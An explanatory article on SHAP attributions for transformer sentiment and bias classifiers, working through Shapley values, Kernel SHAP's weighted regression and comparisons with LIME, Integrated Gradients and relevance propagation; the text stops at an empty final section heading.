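# SHAP for transformer language models: local explanation with a surrogate, and comparison with LIME

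## Background: explaining one prediction word by word

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a method for explaining a single prediction of a machine-learning model. It gives each part of the input a signed score, called an attribution, and the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the full input and its output on an empty one. Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced it in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. For text input, the parts are words or pieces of words, and the model is now usually a transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies large language models.

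### From a sentence to a log-odds

Suppose a transformer labels film reviews as positive or negative. Its input is a sequence of tokens, each a word or part of a word. English tokens mostly correspond to words (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026), while words in other languages tend to be split into smaller pieces. For example, the German title of one of Einstein's papers has 12 words and 27 tokens.

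Inside the transformer, each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers), which a stack of layers revises repeatedly. The layers draw on other tokens through a mechanism called attention. Jurafsky and Martin simplify attention to a weighted sum that mixes the vectors of other tokens into a token's new vector, with more weight on the more relevant ones. They show why a model needs this with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", where "it" means the chicken but would mean the road if "tired" were replaced with "wide". A word's effect in a transformer therefore depends on its neighbours, which causes most of the difficulty in giving each word its own score.

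To make a classifier out of a transformer that has already learned from a large body of text, engineers put a small extra layer on top and train the whole thing on labelled examples. According to *Fine-Tuning BERT for Sequence-Level and Token-Level Applications*, a tutorial on one widely used transformer, training sets the new layer's parameters from scratch and adjusts all the old ones. The layer outputs one raw score per class, the logit, which can be any number at all. A function named softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to 1. With only two classes there is a shortcut. Subtract the negative class's logit from the positive class's, and the result is the log-odds of "positive":

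$$\text{log-odds} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here p is the probability of "positive". Log-odds of 0 correspond to a probability of 0.50, log-odds of 1 to 0.73, and log-odds of −2 to 0.12.

### Why the words of a transformer have no ready-made scores

Some classifiers hardly need an explanation method. Jurafsky and Martin work through an example with logistic regression, which multiplies each feature of a text by a fixed weight and adds the products and a constant to get the log-odds. In their sample review, three words from a list of positive words add 2.5 each, and two from a list of negative words subtract 5 each. The word "no" subtracts another 1.2. First- and second-person pronouns add 1.5, the length of the review adds about 2.9, and the constant adds 0.1. The total is 0.833, which corresponds to a 70% probability that the review is positive. The sum shows how much each feature contributed,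 such as 7.5 from the positive words and −10 from the negative words.

A transformer has no such list of weights, because attention and the layers after it mix the words before the output layer produces its logits. *From TF-IDF to Transformers* (2026), a comparison of sentiment classifiers, applies SHAP to both kinds of model. For a support vector machine, each word's SHAP score was its numerical value in the text times the model's coefficient for it. For the transformers, the researchers systematically masked parts of the sentence, reran the model and calculated each token's score from the results.

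Attention weights measure how much one token's vector feeds into another's inside the network, not how a word affected the final output. They are therefore not a substitute for a word-by-word explanation, even though the model already computes them and they attach numbers to words. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) cites a proof that attention weights cannot be Shapley values, the quantity that SHAP computes.

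### Local explanations and surrogates

A local explanation accounts for one prediction on one input. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Explainability for Large Language Models*, contrast it with global explanation, which aims to describe how a model works overall. Local explanations can reveal faults that an accuracy figure hides. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and got 94% of held-out posts right. The words behind one prediction included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class, so the classifier had picked up an accident of the data.

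Lundberg and Lee start from the observation that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. A complex model is too hard to read to serve as its own explanation, so they use a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the complex one. In SHAP, the surrogate only has to imitate the transformer on altered versions of one sentence. Its output is a constant plus one number for each word that is present. This is the same kind of sum that logistic regression uses for every sentence, but here it applies only to the sentence being explained.

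### Masking, coalitions and the value function

The altered versions come from masking, which means deleting part of the text or replacing it with something neutral. The choice between those two affects the scores, sometimes a lot. A coalition is the set of words left in place in one masked version. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) writes a coalition as a row of zeros and ones, one digit per token, with 1 for a token that stays. The word "coalition" comes from game theory, where it means a group of players who cooperate. In the same vocabulary, the words are the players, and the value function v(S) gives the model's output when only the words in coalition S are present. The base value is the output for the empty coalition, with every word masked.

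This example uses the text "not bad film" and a classifier with the following outputs. The numbers are invented, but a real sentiment model could plausibly produce similar ones.

| Words left in place | Log-odds of "positive", v(S) | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.50 |
| not | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| bad | −2 | 0.12 |
| film | 0 | 0.50 |
| not, bad | 1 | 0.73 |
| not, film | −0.5 | 0.38 |
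| bad, film | −2 | 0.12 |
| not, bad, film | 1 | 0.73 |

On its own, "bad" lowers the output a lot and "not" lowers it a little, but together they express mild praise. "Film" doesn't change the output, whichever other words are present.

The contribution of "not" to the final log-odds of 1 depends on which other words are present, so two correct calculations can give different answers. Deleting "not" from the full text lowers the output from 1 to −2, which suggests a contribution of 3. Adding it to an empty text lowers the output from 0 to −0.5, which suggests a contribution of −0.5.

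The obvious procedure is always to delete the word from the full text, which researchers call leave-one-out. It gives "not" 3, "bad" 1.5 and "film" 0. These add up to 4.5, although the output rose by only 1 over the base value, because leave-one-out credits the full effect of the pair "not bad" to both words. When parts are redundant, it gives them too little credit instead. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010), in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, use the example of the logical expression "1 OR 1", which is still 1 whichever value is hidden. Leave-one-out would therefore give both values a score of zero. The same can happen to "wonderful" and "superb" in a review if either word alone is enough to produce the model's prediction.

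### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley solved this problem by averaging a player's contribution over all the groups he might join. In a later paper, *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, Shapley (1967) defined the value using a random queue: players arrive one at a time, every order is equally likely, and a player's value is the average amount he adds on arrival. One of the paper's examples is a glove market in which one player owns a right glove and two others own a left glove each. A pair sells for one dollar, and odd gloves are worthless. The owner of the right glove adds nothing if he arrives first, which happens in a third of the orders, and a dollar otherwise, so his value is two thirds of a dollar. Each owner of a left glove gets only a sixth of a dollar, because there are more left gloves than right ones.

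The words in "not bad film" can join the coalition in six orders, but they always keep their places in the sentence. Each row below shows how much the log-odds change when each word joins.

| Order of joining | not | bad | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, bad, film | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| not, film, bad | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
| bad, not, film | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| bad, film, not | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| film, not, bad | −0.5 | +1.5 | 0 |
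| film, bad, not | +3 | −2 | 0 |
| **Average (Shapley value)** | **1.25** | **−0.25** | **0** |

The averages sum to 1, which is the final output minus the base value. They must, because each row is a path from the empty text to the full one and therefore also sums to 1.

The score of −0.25 for "bad" is the average of two large opposite effects. Adding "bad" before "not" lowers the log-odds by 2, while adding it after "not" raises them by 1.5.

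Writing out every order soon becomes hopeless, and the usual formula groups together the orders that have the same words ahead of word i:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

N is the set of all n words, S runs over every coalition without word i, and |S| is the number of words in S. The square bracket holds the change in output when word i joins S. The fraction in front is the share of all n! orders in which precisely the words of S come before i: there are |S|! ways to arrange the words ahead of it and (n − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those behind. For "not", the empty coalition gets a weight of 1/3, "bad" alone and "film" alone get 1/6 each, and "bad" with "film" gets 1/3. The sum is then

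$$\tfrac13(-0.5)+\tfrac16(3)+\tfrac16(-0.5)+\tfrac13(3)=1.25$$

as before.

Why this average and not some other? The classic answer is a uniqueness theorem. Štrumbelj and Kononenko state it with four conditions, or axioms, and the Shapley value is the only rule that meets them all:

- *Efficiency:* the scores add up to the whole change in output. Lundberg and Lee's name for the corresponding property of an explanation is local accuracy.
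- *Symmetry:* two words that have the same effect in every coalition get the same score.
- *Dummy:* a word that never changes the output, like "film" here, gets zero.
- *Additivity:* if one adds the outputs of two models, each word's score is the sum of its scores under the two.

In the "1 OR 1" case, Štrumbelj and Kononenko take the probability of a 1 to be 3/4 when both values are unknown. Knowing both raises it to 1, so the two contributions must sum to 1/4 (efficiency). They must also be equal (symmetry), so each value gets 1/8.

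Given a value function, the theorem determines how to divide the change in output among the words, but not which value function to use. Two people can compute exact Shapley values for the same sentence and get different results if one masks words by deleting them and the other replaces them with a neutral symbol, because the two masking methods define different value functions.

Computing the values exactly takes one run of the model per coalition. Three words make only eight coalitions, but each further word doubles the number, so a sentence of 20 tokens has 1,048,576. Running a transformer that many times to explain one sentence is impractical, so in practice SHAP estimates the values from a much smaller number of runs.

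### How the method came about

Shapley published his solution in 1953, in *A value for n-person games*. He wanted to determine what taking part in a game is worth to a player, and he deduced this value from three axioms. Hart (2008), in the dictionary entry *Shapley Value*, describes it as a central concept of cooperative game theory, with applications in economics and politics.

The step to single predictions came more than half a century later, in a 2010 paper by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. They wanted one explanation method that would work for any classifier, so that users could switch to a better model without learning a new kind of explanation. The general methods they knew of altered one feature at a time, so they failed on cases like "1 OR 1", where changing either input alone leaves the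 result the same. Their method considered all subsets of features. To "remove" a feature, they averaged the model's predictions over the values the feature could have taken, and they used sampling to limit the computation.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME in 2016 without drawing on game theory. LIME runs the model on randomly masked copies of an input and fits a small linear surrogate to the results, giving more weight to copies closer to the original. A year later, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME and the sampling approach of Štrumbelj and Kononenko, all explain a prediction with the same kind of additive surrogate. They also proved that a regression like LIME's returns the Shapley values if its weights are changed in a particular way.

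## How SHAP fits a simple model to one prediction

Lundberg and Lee derive the Shapley values both from properties that any good explanation should have and from the reweighted regression. The regression is more practical because it can estimate the values from a sample of the coalitions, while the Shapley formula needs all of them.

### An explanation as a small model

Lundberg and Lee treat an explanation as a model in its own right, which they call the explanation model. It has the form

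$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

M is the number of parts (n in the earlier formula). Each z′ᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent, φᵢ is the attribution of that part, and φ₀ is a constant. A separate function turns the row of ones and zeros back into text for the transformer. For example, if the original text is "not bad film", the row 1, 0, 1 becomes that text with "bad" masked.

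With three words, the surrogate has only four numbers to fit eight outputs of the transformer. With 20 words, it has 21 numbers for more than a million outputs. Unless the transformer's output happens to be a sum of separate effects of each word, the surrogate will get some outputs wrong, so one has to decide which outputs it must match.

### Three properties, and a fourth that the theorem needs

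Lundberg and Lee ask for three things:

- *Local accuracy:* as before, the constant and the scores add up to the model's output on the full text.
- *Missingness:* a part that is absent from the original input gets a score of zero.
- *Consistency:* if the model changes so that a part contributes more than before, or the same, in every coalition, the score of that part does not fall.

Missingness matters when the input has slots for absent parts, as when a review is represented by a long word list but contains only a few of those words. When the parts are the words of the sentence itself, they are all present, so the condition has no effect.

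Consistency means that if a model changes so that a word's effect grows or stays the same whichever other words are present, the word's score does not fall. In "not bad film", adding "not" changes the log-odds by −0.5 if "bad" is absent and by 3 if "bad" is present. If retraining the classifier raises the 3 to 4 and leaves the −0.5 unchanged, the Shapley value of "not" rises from 1.25 to 1.75. A method that gave "not" a lower score after this change would violate consistency, and its users could not compare the scores of two versions of a model.

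Lundberg and Lee state in their first theorem that only one explanation of the additive form has all three properties, and that its scores are the Shapley values. They conclude that any method with other scores violates local accuracy or consistency.

The theorem is false as stated, but adding a symmetry condition repairs it. It rests on a 1985 result by the game theorist H. Peyton Young, who characterised the Shapley value by efficiency, symmetry and a monotonicity condition that corresponds to consistency. Lundberg and Lee left out symmetry because they thought consistency implied it. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample, a method that deletes the parts one at a time in a fixed order and credits each with the resulting drop in output.

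Applied to "not bad film" from left to right, this rule gives "not" 3, "bad" −2 and "film" 0. The scores add up to 1, as local accuracy requires. The rule is also consistent, because each score is the word's contribution in one particular coalition, so if the word's contribution rises in every coalition, its score rises too. These scores match the row in the earlier table of joining orders where "film" joins first and "not" last. Words can be credited strictly in reading order without breaking any of the three properties.

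Symmetry rules out the fixed-order rule. In van Batenburg's example, a model's output is 0 with neither of two features, 1 with either alone and 3 with both. The features are interchangeable, yet the fixed-order rule gives one of them 2 and the other 1. The Shapley value gives each 1.5. When symmetry is required again, the Shapley values are again the only solution, which van Batenburg proves in full. The thesis also corrects the weights in the 2017 paper's formula, which do not satisfy local accuracy. The corrected formula is equivalent to the one in the background section.

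Even the repaired theorem takes the value function as given. Lundberg and Lee define v(S) as a conditional expectation, meaning the model's average output over inputs that match the explained input on the features in S. In *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out that the axioms then hold for this average and not necessarily for the model. They trained a linear model to predict diabetes progression from ten features, and it used only three. With conditional expectations over the training data, the seven unused features still received nonzero scores, because fixing a feature changes which patients are included in the average. If the value function instead replaces each absent word with one fixed symbol, a word that never affects the transformer's output gets a score of zero.

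### The weights that turn a regression into Shapley values

LIME fits its surrogate by making a weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible, usually with a penalty for complexity. Lundberg and Lee call its settings heuristic and ask which settings would return the Shapley values. Their second theorem gives the answer: no penalty, squared errors, and a weight that depends only on the number s of parts present:

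$$\pi(s)=\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

The symbol in the large brackets is the number of coalitions of size s. This weighting is called the Shapley kernel. For a text of four words it gives the following weights:

| Words present, s | Number of coalitions | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1/4 |
| 2 | 6 | 1/8 |
| 3 | 4 | 1/4 |

The weights are highest for coalitions that contain very few or nearly all of the words and lowest for those that contain about half, and the difference grows quickly with the length of the text. In a text of 20 words, a coalition of one word or of 19 words has a weight of 1/20, almost 49,000 times that of a coalition of ten. There are 184,756 coalitions of ten, though, so they still matter as a group. The smallest and largest coalitions get the most weight because they show the effect of a single word, either without any neighbours or with all of them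 in place. That effect is harder to isolate in a half-masked text because many words are missing at once.

The formula breaks down for the empty text and the full text, where s or M − s is zero and the weight becomes infinite. An infinite weight means that even the smallest error there would cost more than any error elsewhere, so the surrogate has to be exact at both points. This amounts to two constraints:

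$$\phi_0=v(\varnothing),\qquad \phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i=v(N)$$

The first constraint sets the constant to the base value, and the second is local accuracy. Lundberg and Lee suggest using the constraints to eliminate two of the unknowns before solving the regression. Programmers can also replace the infinite weights with a large number, and *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (2024) mentions one million as a common choice. The constant and the feature values then add up to almost exactly the model's output.

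Lundberg and Lee note that while preparing their paper they found an equivalent formulation of this idea in econometrics, from 1988. Their proof omits details, as Pelegrina, Duarte and Grabisch (2022) point out in *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values*. Van Batenburg's thesis also gives a complete proof of this theorem.

### The regression for "not bad film"

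With M = 3, the kernel gives 2/(3 · 1 · 2) = 1/3 for coalitions of one word and 2/(3 · 2 · 1) = 1/3 for coalitions of two. All six weights are equal, so leaving them out of the sum doesn't change where the minimum lies.

Write a, b and c for the scores of "not", "bad" and "film". The base value is 0, so φ₀ = 0, and the output on the full text is 1, so a + b + c = 1. For each of the other six coalitions, the error is the surrogate's output minus the classifier's. The sum of squared errors is

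$$(a+0.5)^2+(b+2)^2+c^2+(a+b-1)^2+(a+c+0.5)^2+(b+c+2)^2$$

Replacing c with 1 − a − b leaves two unknowns:

$$(a+0.5)^2+(a-3)^2+(b+2)^2+(b-1.5)^2+2(a+b-1)^2$$

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to a and b are both zero, which gives

$$8a+4b=9,\qquad 4a+8b=3$$

The solution is a = 1.25 and b = −0.25, so c = 0. These are the Shapley values calculated from the six joining orders.

The surrogate is now complete, and one can check how well it imitates the classifier:

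| Words left in place | Classifier | Surrogate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| bad | −2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| film | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| not, bad | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| not, film | −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.75 |
| bad, film | −2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| not, bad, film | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The simple model matches the original model exactly when all the words are present and when none are, as the constraints require. It fits the other inputs poorly, and when "not" is the only word present, its output even has the wrong sign. No other scores that meet the constraints give a lower total weighted squared error, so the errors come from the model's additive form rather than from the fitting.

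Why does this weighting work for texts of any length? Lundberg and Lee's intuition is that a Shapley value is a difference between two averages, and an average is itself the best least-squares estimate of a set of numbers. A short calculation makes the connection exact. Set the derivatives of the weighted sum to zero, with the total of the scores fixed, and subtract the equation for word j from the equation for word i. With the Shapley kernel, what remains is

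$$\phi_i-\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-2)!}{(M-1)!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})\bigr]$$

Subtracting the Shapley formula for j from the one for i gives the same expression. The regression and the formula therefore give the same difference between any two words' scores. They also give the same total, so every score must be the same. For "not" and "bad", the coalition S is either empty or contains only "film". Both cases have a weight of 1/2, and in both the output with "not" is 1.5 higher than the output with "bad". The two scores should therefore differ by 1.5, which matches their actual difference.

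### Kernel SHAP, step by step

Kernel SHAP applies this regression to a sample of the coalitions. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write out the procedure, which for text looks like this:

1. Run the model on the full text and on the fully masked text. These two outputs give v(N) and the base value, which fix the constraints.
2. Draw coalitions at random, leaving out the empty and the full one, with probabilities proportional to the Shapley kernel. With four words, each coalition of one or three words has a probability of 1/11, and each coalition of two has a probability of 1/22.
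3. Build the masked text for each coalition that came up.
4. Run the model on these texts and record the chosen output, such as the log-odds of "positive".
5. Find the scores that minimise the squared errors over the sample, subject to the constraints. Every draw counts equally here, because the kernel has already determined how often each coalition comes up.

The last step has a closed solution, so no iterative training is necessary:

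$$\hat\phi=\hat A^{-1}\left(\hat b-\mathbf 1\,\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\hat b-v(N)+v(\varnothing)}{\mathbf 1^{\top}\hat A^{-1}\mathbf 1}\right)$$

The matrix records how often each pair of words appears together in the sample, with the frequency of each single word on its diagonal. Each word's entry in the vector b̂ is the model's output minus the base value, summed over the draws that contain the word and divided by the total number of draws. The bold 1 is a column of ones. The fraction measures how far the sum of the scores would be from the right total without the constraint on the full text, and the formula corrects for this gap.

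This correction can be large. With each of the six coalitions of "not bad film" drawn once, the uncorrected scores are 0.55 for "not", −0.95 for "bad" and −0.70 for "film". They add up to −1.1, although the log-odds rose by 1. The correction splits the missing 2.1 equally, adding 0.7 to each word's score, which brings the scores to 1.25, −0.25 and 0. Before the correction, "film" had a negative score even though it has no effect on the classifier.

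Kernel SHAP uses every masked text to estimate all the scores at once, so it needs fewer masked texts than the earlier sampling method, which estimates each part's score separately. Covert and Lee show that the scores converge to the Shapley values as the sample grows. Scores from a limited sample contain sampling error, discussed below.

### A check on a real transformer

The Python package shapiq computes Shapley values and related quantities. shapiq's *Explaining Sentiment Analysis* applies Kernel SHAP to DistilBERT, a compact transformer, in a version trained on film reviews from the website IMDb. The sentence is "I really loved this amazing film". Each of its six words is one part, and the model's mask symbol stands in for any word that is absent. The package shifts the sentiment score so that the fully masked text gets 0, and on this scale the full sentence gets 0.472. With a budget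 of 50 evaluations, the attributions are:

| Word | Attribution |
|---|---|
| I | 0.043 |
| really | 0.137 |
| loved | 0.147 |
| this | −0.019 |
| amazing | 0.156 |
| film | 0.008 |
| **Sum** | **0.472** |

The sum matches the output on the full sentence, so local accuracy holds. Because of the shift, 0.472 is the increase in the model's score from six mask symbols to the full sentence, not the raw score for the sentence.

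The scores look sensible, with "amazing", "loved" and "really" far above the rest. The matching sum is not evidence that they are right, because the regression has to satisfy that constraint whatever coalitions it gets. A score of about 0.079 for every word would also give a matching sum. A mismatch, however, points to a mistake in the set-up, such as comparing log-odds scores with a probability output or using the wrong base value.

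There is little reason to sample coalitions for a sentence this short. Six words have only 64 coalitions, so 14 more evaluations would have covered them all and removed the sampling error.

### In what sense SHAP is a surrogate method

Kernel SHAP fits a new set of coefficients for each sentence. The survey by Zhao and colleagues classifies SHAP as a surrogate-model method, but says that it does not build a local explanation model for each instance, as LIME does, and instead computes Shapley values using the entire dataset. That description is wrong for Kernel SHAP and hard to reconcile with the 2017 paper, which treats every explanation as a model. Kernel SHAP needs a dataset only if the value function fills the gaps with material from other inputs. The shapiq example needs only the sentence, the mask symbol and the trained model.

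The survey is right that some methods compute the scores without fitting a model. Averaging over the six joining orders of "not bad film" involves no fitting, and neither does the sampling method of Štrumbelj and Kononenko. Yet both give the same results as the regression. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) list Kernel SHAP, exact Shapley values and certain weighted regressions as ways to compute one quantity, and the documentation of shapiq describes Shapley values as the coefficients of a regression problem. Putting the scores into the additive formula therefore gives a surrogate, the best-fitting additive model under the Shapley kernel, whichever method was used to compute them.

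Pelegrina and colleagues replace the additive model with a Choquet integral, a function that can represent interactions between parts. Its parameters include the same Shapley values, plus a number for each pair of parts, which the additive model lacks. For "not" and "bad", that number is 3.5, the amount by which their joint effect exceeds the sum of their separate effects.

A more serious disagreement concerns the word "local". Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, argue that eight popular explanation methods, including LIME and Kernel SHAP, all approximate the model with a simpler one in some neighbourhood of the input. The methods differ in which neighbourhood they use and how they measure error. The claim follows almost directly from the definition of Kernel SHAP, which uses a linear model, squared error, and masked copies of the input drawn according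 to the Shapley kernel. Han and colleagues also compared existing implementations of seven methods with their own versions on 100 test inputs from tables of health and credit data, and the explanations matched closely.

They therefore warn that if the simple model cannot reproduce the complex one everywhere, an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood must fit badly in another. Their experiments illustrate this. Kernel SHAP and LIME were among the best methods at identifying unimportant features when the test replaced features with zero, but gradient-based methods did better when the test added small random amounts to the features instead.

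In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) explicitly reject this account. They write that Shapley values depend on the input itself, not its neighbourhood, and involve no local function approximation.

Both papers describe the calculation correctly, but they mean different things by a neighbourhood. For Han and colleagues, it consists of masked copies of the text, including some very far from the original. The Shapley kernel gives a copy with one word left the same weight as a copy with one word missing. Bordt and von Luxburg mean inputs with slightly different values, which for "not bad film" might include "not awful film". None of the eight coalitions contains "awful", so the classifier's output for that sentence could be anything without changing the SHAP scores. SHAP is a surrogate method in the sense that its scores define an additive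 model of one sentence and its masked copies, but the method does not ensure that this model is accurate for similar sentences.

Bordt and von Luxburg also explain the surrogate's errors. Any value function of the usual kind can be split into a base value, an effect for each part alone, and an extra effect for each group of parts. A part's Shapley value is its own effect plus an equal share of the extra effect of every group it belongs to, such as half for a pair or a third for a group of three. In "not bad film", the separate effects are −0.5 for "not" and −2 for "bad", and the pair adds 3.5. Each word gets half of that, 1.75, so the Shapley values are 1.25 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad". The surrogate is therefore off by 1.75 when only one of the two words is present, because it includes half of an effect that occurs only when both are.

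The surrogate is exact if the model has no group effects to divide among the features. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this on a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature. They trained the model on travel survey data and ran the standard Kernel SHAP software on it. For the feature they plotted, the scores lay almost exactly on the model's own curve. The surrogate isn't guaranteed to be exact for a transformer, and you can't tell from the scores alone whether it is. For example, the surrogate for "not bad film" has the same SHAP scores as the classifier, but it rates "not" on its own at 1.25, while the classifier rates it at −0.5.

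## Why SHAP is used for transformers, and when another method fits better

Practitioners use SHAP on transformers even though its surrogate can fit them poorly. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language models, ten in industry and five at universities. All 15 had used perturbation-based methods, which alter the input and record how the output changes. Eight named SHAP and seven named LIME. Six had used gradient-based methods, which calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input. Most of the projects the interviewees described were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or misinformation.

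The interviewers only recruited people with experience in explainability, so the counts reflect what specialists choose and don't measure how common explanations are in industry. Eleven of the 15 specialists said the methods did not meet their goals. They complained about heavy computation, slow results and unmaintained libraries. The interviews ended in September 2024, and Dhaini and colleagues expected people to rely less on SHAP and LIME as they moved to larger models.

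### Do the usual reasons hold up?

SHAP needs only a model's inputs and outputs, so it can explain a classifier that runs on another company's servers, as long as the service returns a score and not just a label. This advantage matters much less to people who have the model on their own machine, since they can also compute gradients.

SHAP also works across architectures. The sentiment comparison in the background section applied it to a support vector machine and to transformers. But using the same procedure on two models doesn't make their scores comparable. Two transformers may split a sentence into different tokens and use different mask symbols, in which case both the players and the value function differ.

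A third reason to use SHAP is that its scores have a sign and are in the units of the output. If the output is a probability, a score of 0.14 means the word raises it by 14 percentage points on average over the joining orders. Attention weights have neither property, because they are never negative and the weights that one token gives to the others sum to 1 whatever the model predicts. Gradient methods and relevance propagation (explained below) also produce signed scores that add up to a meaningful total, so this is a reason to prefer SHAP to attention weights, but not to those methods.

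Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Ghosh (2025) recounts in *Explaining News Bias Detection* that Jain and Wallace argued the weights do not necessarily give faithful explanations, and that Wiegreffe and Pinter replied with cases in which they are informative. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) adds that attention weights leave out much of the computation, including the vectors that attention mixes and the layers that process the result. It also cites a finding that transformers can still perform well when fixed patterns replace the learned attention. These criticisms count against reading attention weights as explanations, but they don't show that SHAP's scores are right.

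The last reason to use SHAP is that the Python library shap includes an explainer for text classifiers that handles the tokens and the masking. Gradient methods have a comparable library, captum, so this convenience is mostly an advantage over relevance propagation, which needs special rules for each type of layer.

### An example: two detectors of biased news

Ghosh used SHAP to compare two transformers that label news sentences as biased or not biased. One, bias-detector, came from an earlier project by Ghosh and two colleagues. The other, DA-RoBERTa-BABE-FT (DA-RoBERTa), had extra training on text from its field before it learned the task. The test sentences came from BABE, a dataset of news sentences labelled by experts.

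Ghosh used SHAP to explain the probability that each model gave to the label "biased". For each model, Ghosh took up to 100 sentences of each of three types: correctly flagged as biased, wrongly flagged as biased, and correctly passed as unbiased. Bias-detector had only 37 false alarms and DA-RoBERTa had 12, so their samples contained 237 and 212 sentences. The shap library scored each token, and Ghosh added up the token scores within each word.

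Both models relied mainly on emotional and judgmental language. The top words for bias-detector included "boasted", "bloated" and "dubious", and those for DA-RoBERTa included "heartlessness", "flippantly" and "lashed". The models differed more in their mistakes. Bias-detector's scores were larger on average in false alarms than in correctly flagged sentences, and judgmental words dominated both groups. DA-RoBERTa's scores were smaller in false alarms, where function words and words about time contributed more.

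Ghosh concluded that bias-detector treats emotive wording as sufficient evidence of bias and therefore flags neutral reporting too often, while DA-RoBERTa considers context more, such as whether a loaded word appears in a quotation. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The DA-RoBERTa pattern is based on 12 false alarms. The size of the SHAP scores also partly reflects each model's confidence, because the scores add up to the predicted probability minus the base value. In false alarms, bias-detector gave "biased" an average probability of 0.80 and DA-RoBERTa gave it 0.67, so larger scores for bias-detector are unsurprising.

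The paper's claim that DA-RoBERTa makes 63% fewer false alarms also needs correcting. That figure compares 15.6% with 5.7%, the shares of false alarms in the SHAP samples (37 of 237 and 12 of 212). The paper's accuracy, precision and recall imply a test set of 1,000 sentences, 441 of them unbiased. The actual false-alarm rates are therefore 8.4% and 2.7%, a reduction of 68%.

The same figures imply that DA-RoBERTa missed 165 biased sentences and bias-detector missed 111, which brings their total errors to 177 and 148. Ghosh cites a significance test to support the difference in false alarms, but that test compares all errors, and bias-detector made fewer. The SHAP analysis left out the missed sentences, so it doesn't explain the kind of error that DA-RoBERTa makes more often than bias-detector.

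### How the alternatives work

Integrated Gradients, the best-known gradient method for this purpose, starts from a baseline input, such as a text made up entirely of padding symbols. It moves in small steps from the baseline's vectors to those of the real text and adds up the gradients along the way. For coordinate j of the input vectors, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_j=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)\,d\alpha$$

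Here f is the model's output, x the real input, x′ the baseline, and α the fraction of the way from one to the other. A token's score is the sum of its coordinates' scores. The scores of all tokens add up to f(x) − f(x′), apart from a small error due to the finite number of steps.

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from the output. It divides the output score among the neurons of the layer below, then divides each neuron's share again, until it reaches the tokens. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) explains that in an ordinary linear layer, each neuron's share is proportional to its contribution. If two neurons contributed 3 and 1 to a neuron whose share is 8, they get 6 and 2. Other types of layer need other rules, and researchers disagree about which rules suit attention.

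You and colleagues use a multiplication to show a weakness of this approach. A program can calculate 2 × 3 × 4 as (2 × 3) × 4 or as 2 × (3 × 4), and the result is 24 either way. A common rule for products splits the relevance equally between the two factors at each step, so the scores depend on the brackets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients do not have this problem. In the table, both use zero for an absent number:

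| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance propagation, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Relevance propagation, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| SHAP | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 |

The same thing happened when You and colleagues built two small attention networks that computed the same function in a different order. The relevance scores from the two networks had a correlation of 0.79, while those from Integrated Gradients matched perfectly. These networks lacked standard attention's softmax step, which prevents this kind of direct test on an ordinary transformer.

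The methods also differ in what they require:

| Method | Access needed | Cost of one explanation | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Inputs and output scores | Many forward runs | Signed; add up to the output minus the base value |
| Attention weights | Weights inside the network | One forward run | Never negative; not in units of the output |
| Integrated Gradients | Gradients | A forward and a backward pass per step | Signed; add up to the output minus the baseline output |
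| Relevance propagation | Every layer, with a rule for each type | One forward and one backward pass | Signed; add up to the output under the usual rules |

Some of these differences may shrink. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) presents a version of relevance propagation that does not have to be rewritten for each architecture, because it follows the graph of operations that deep-learning software already records.

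### How far the results differ

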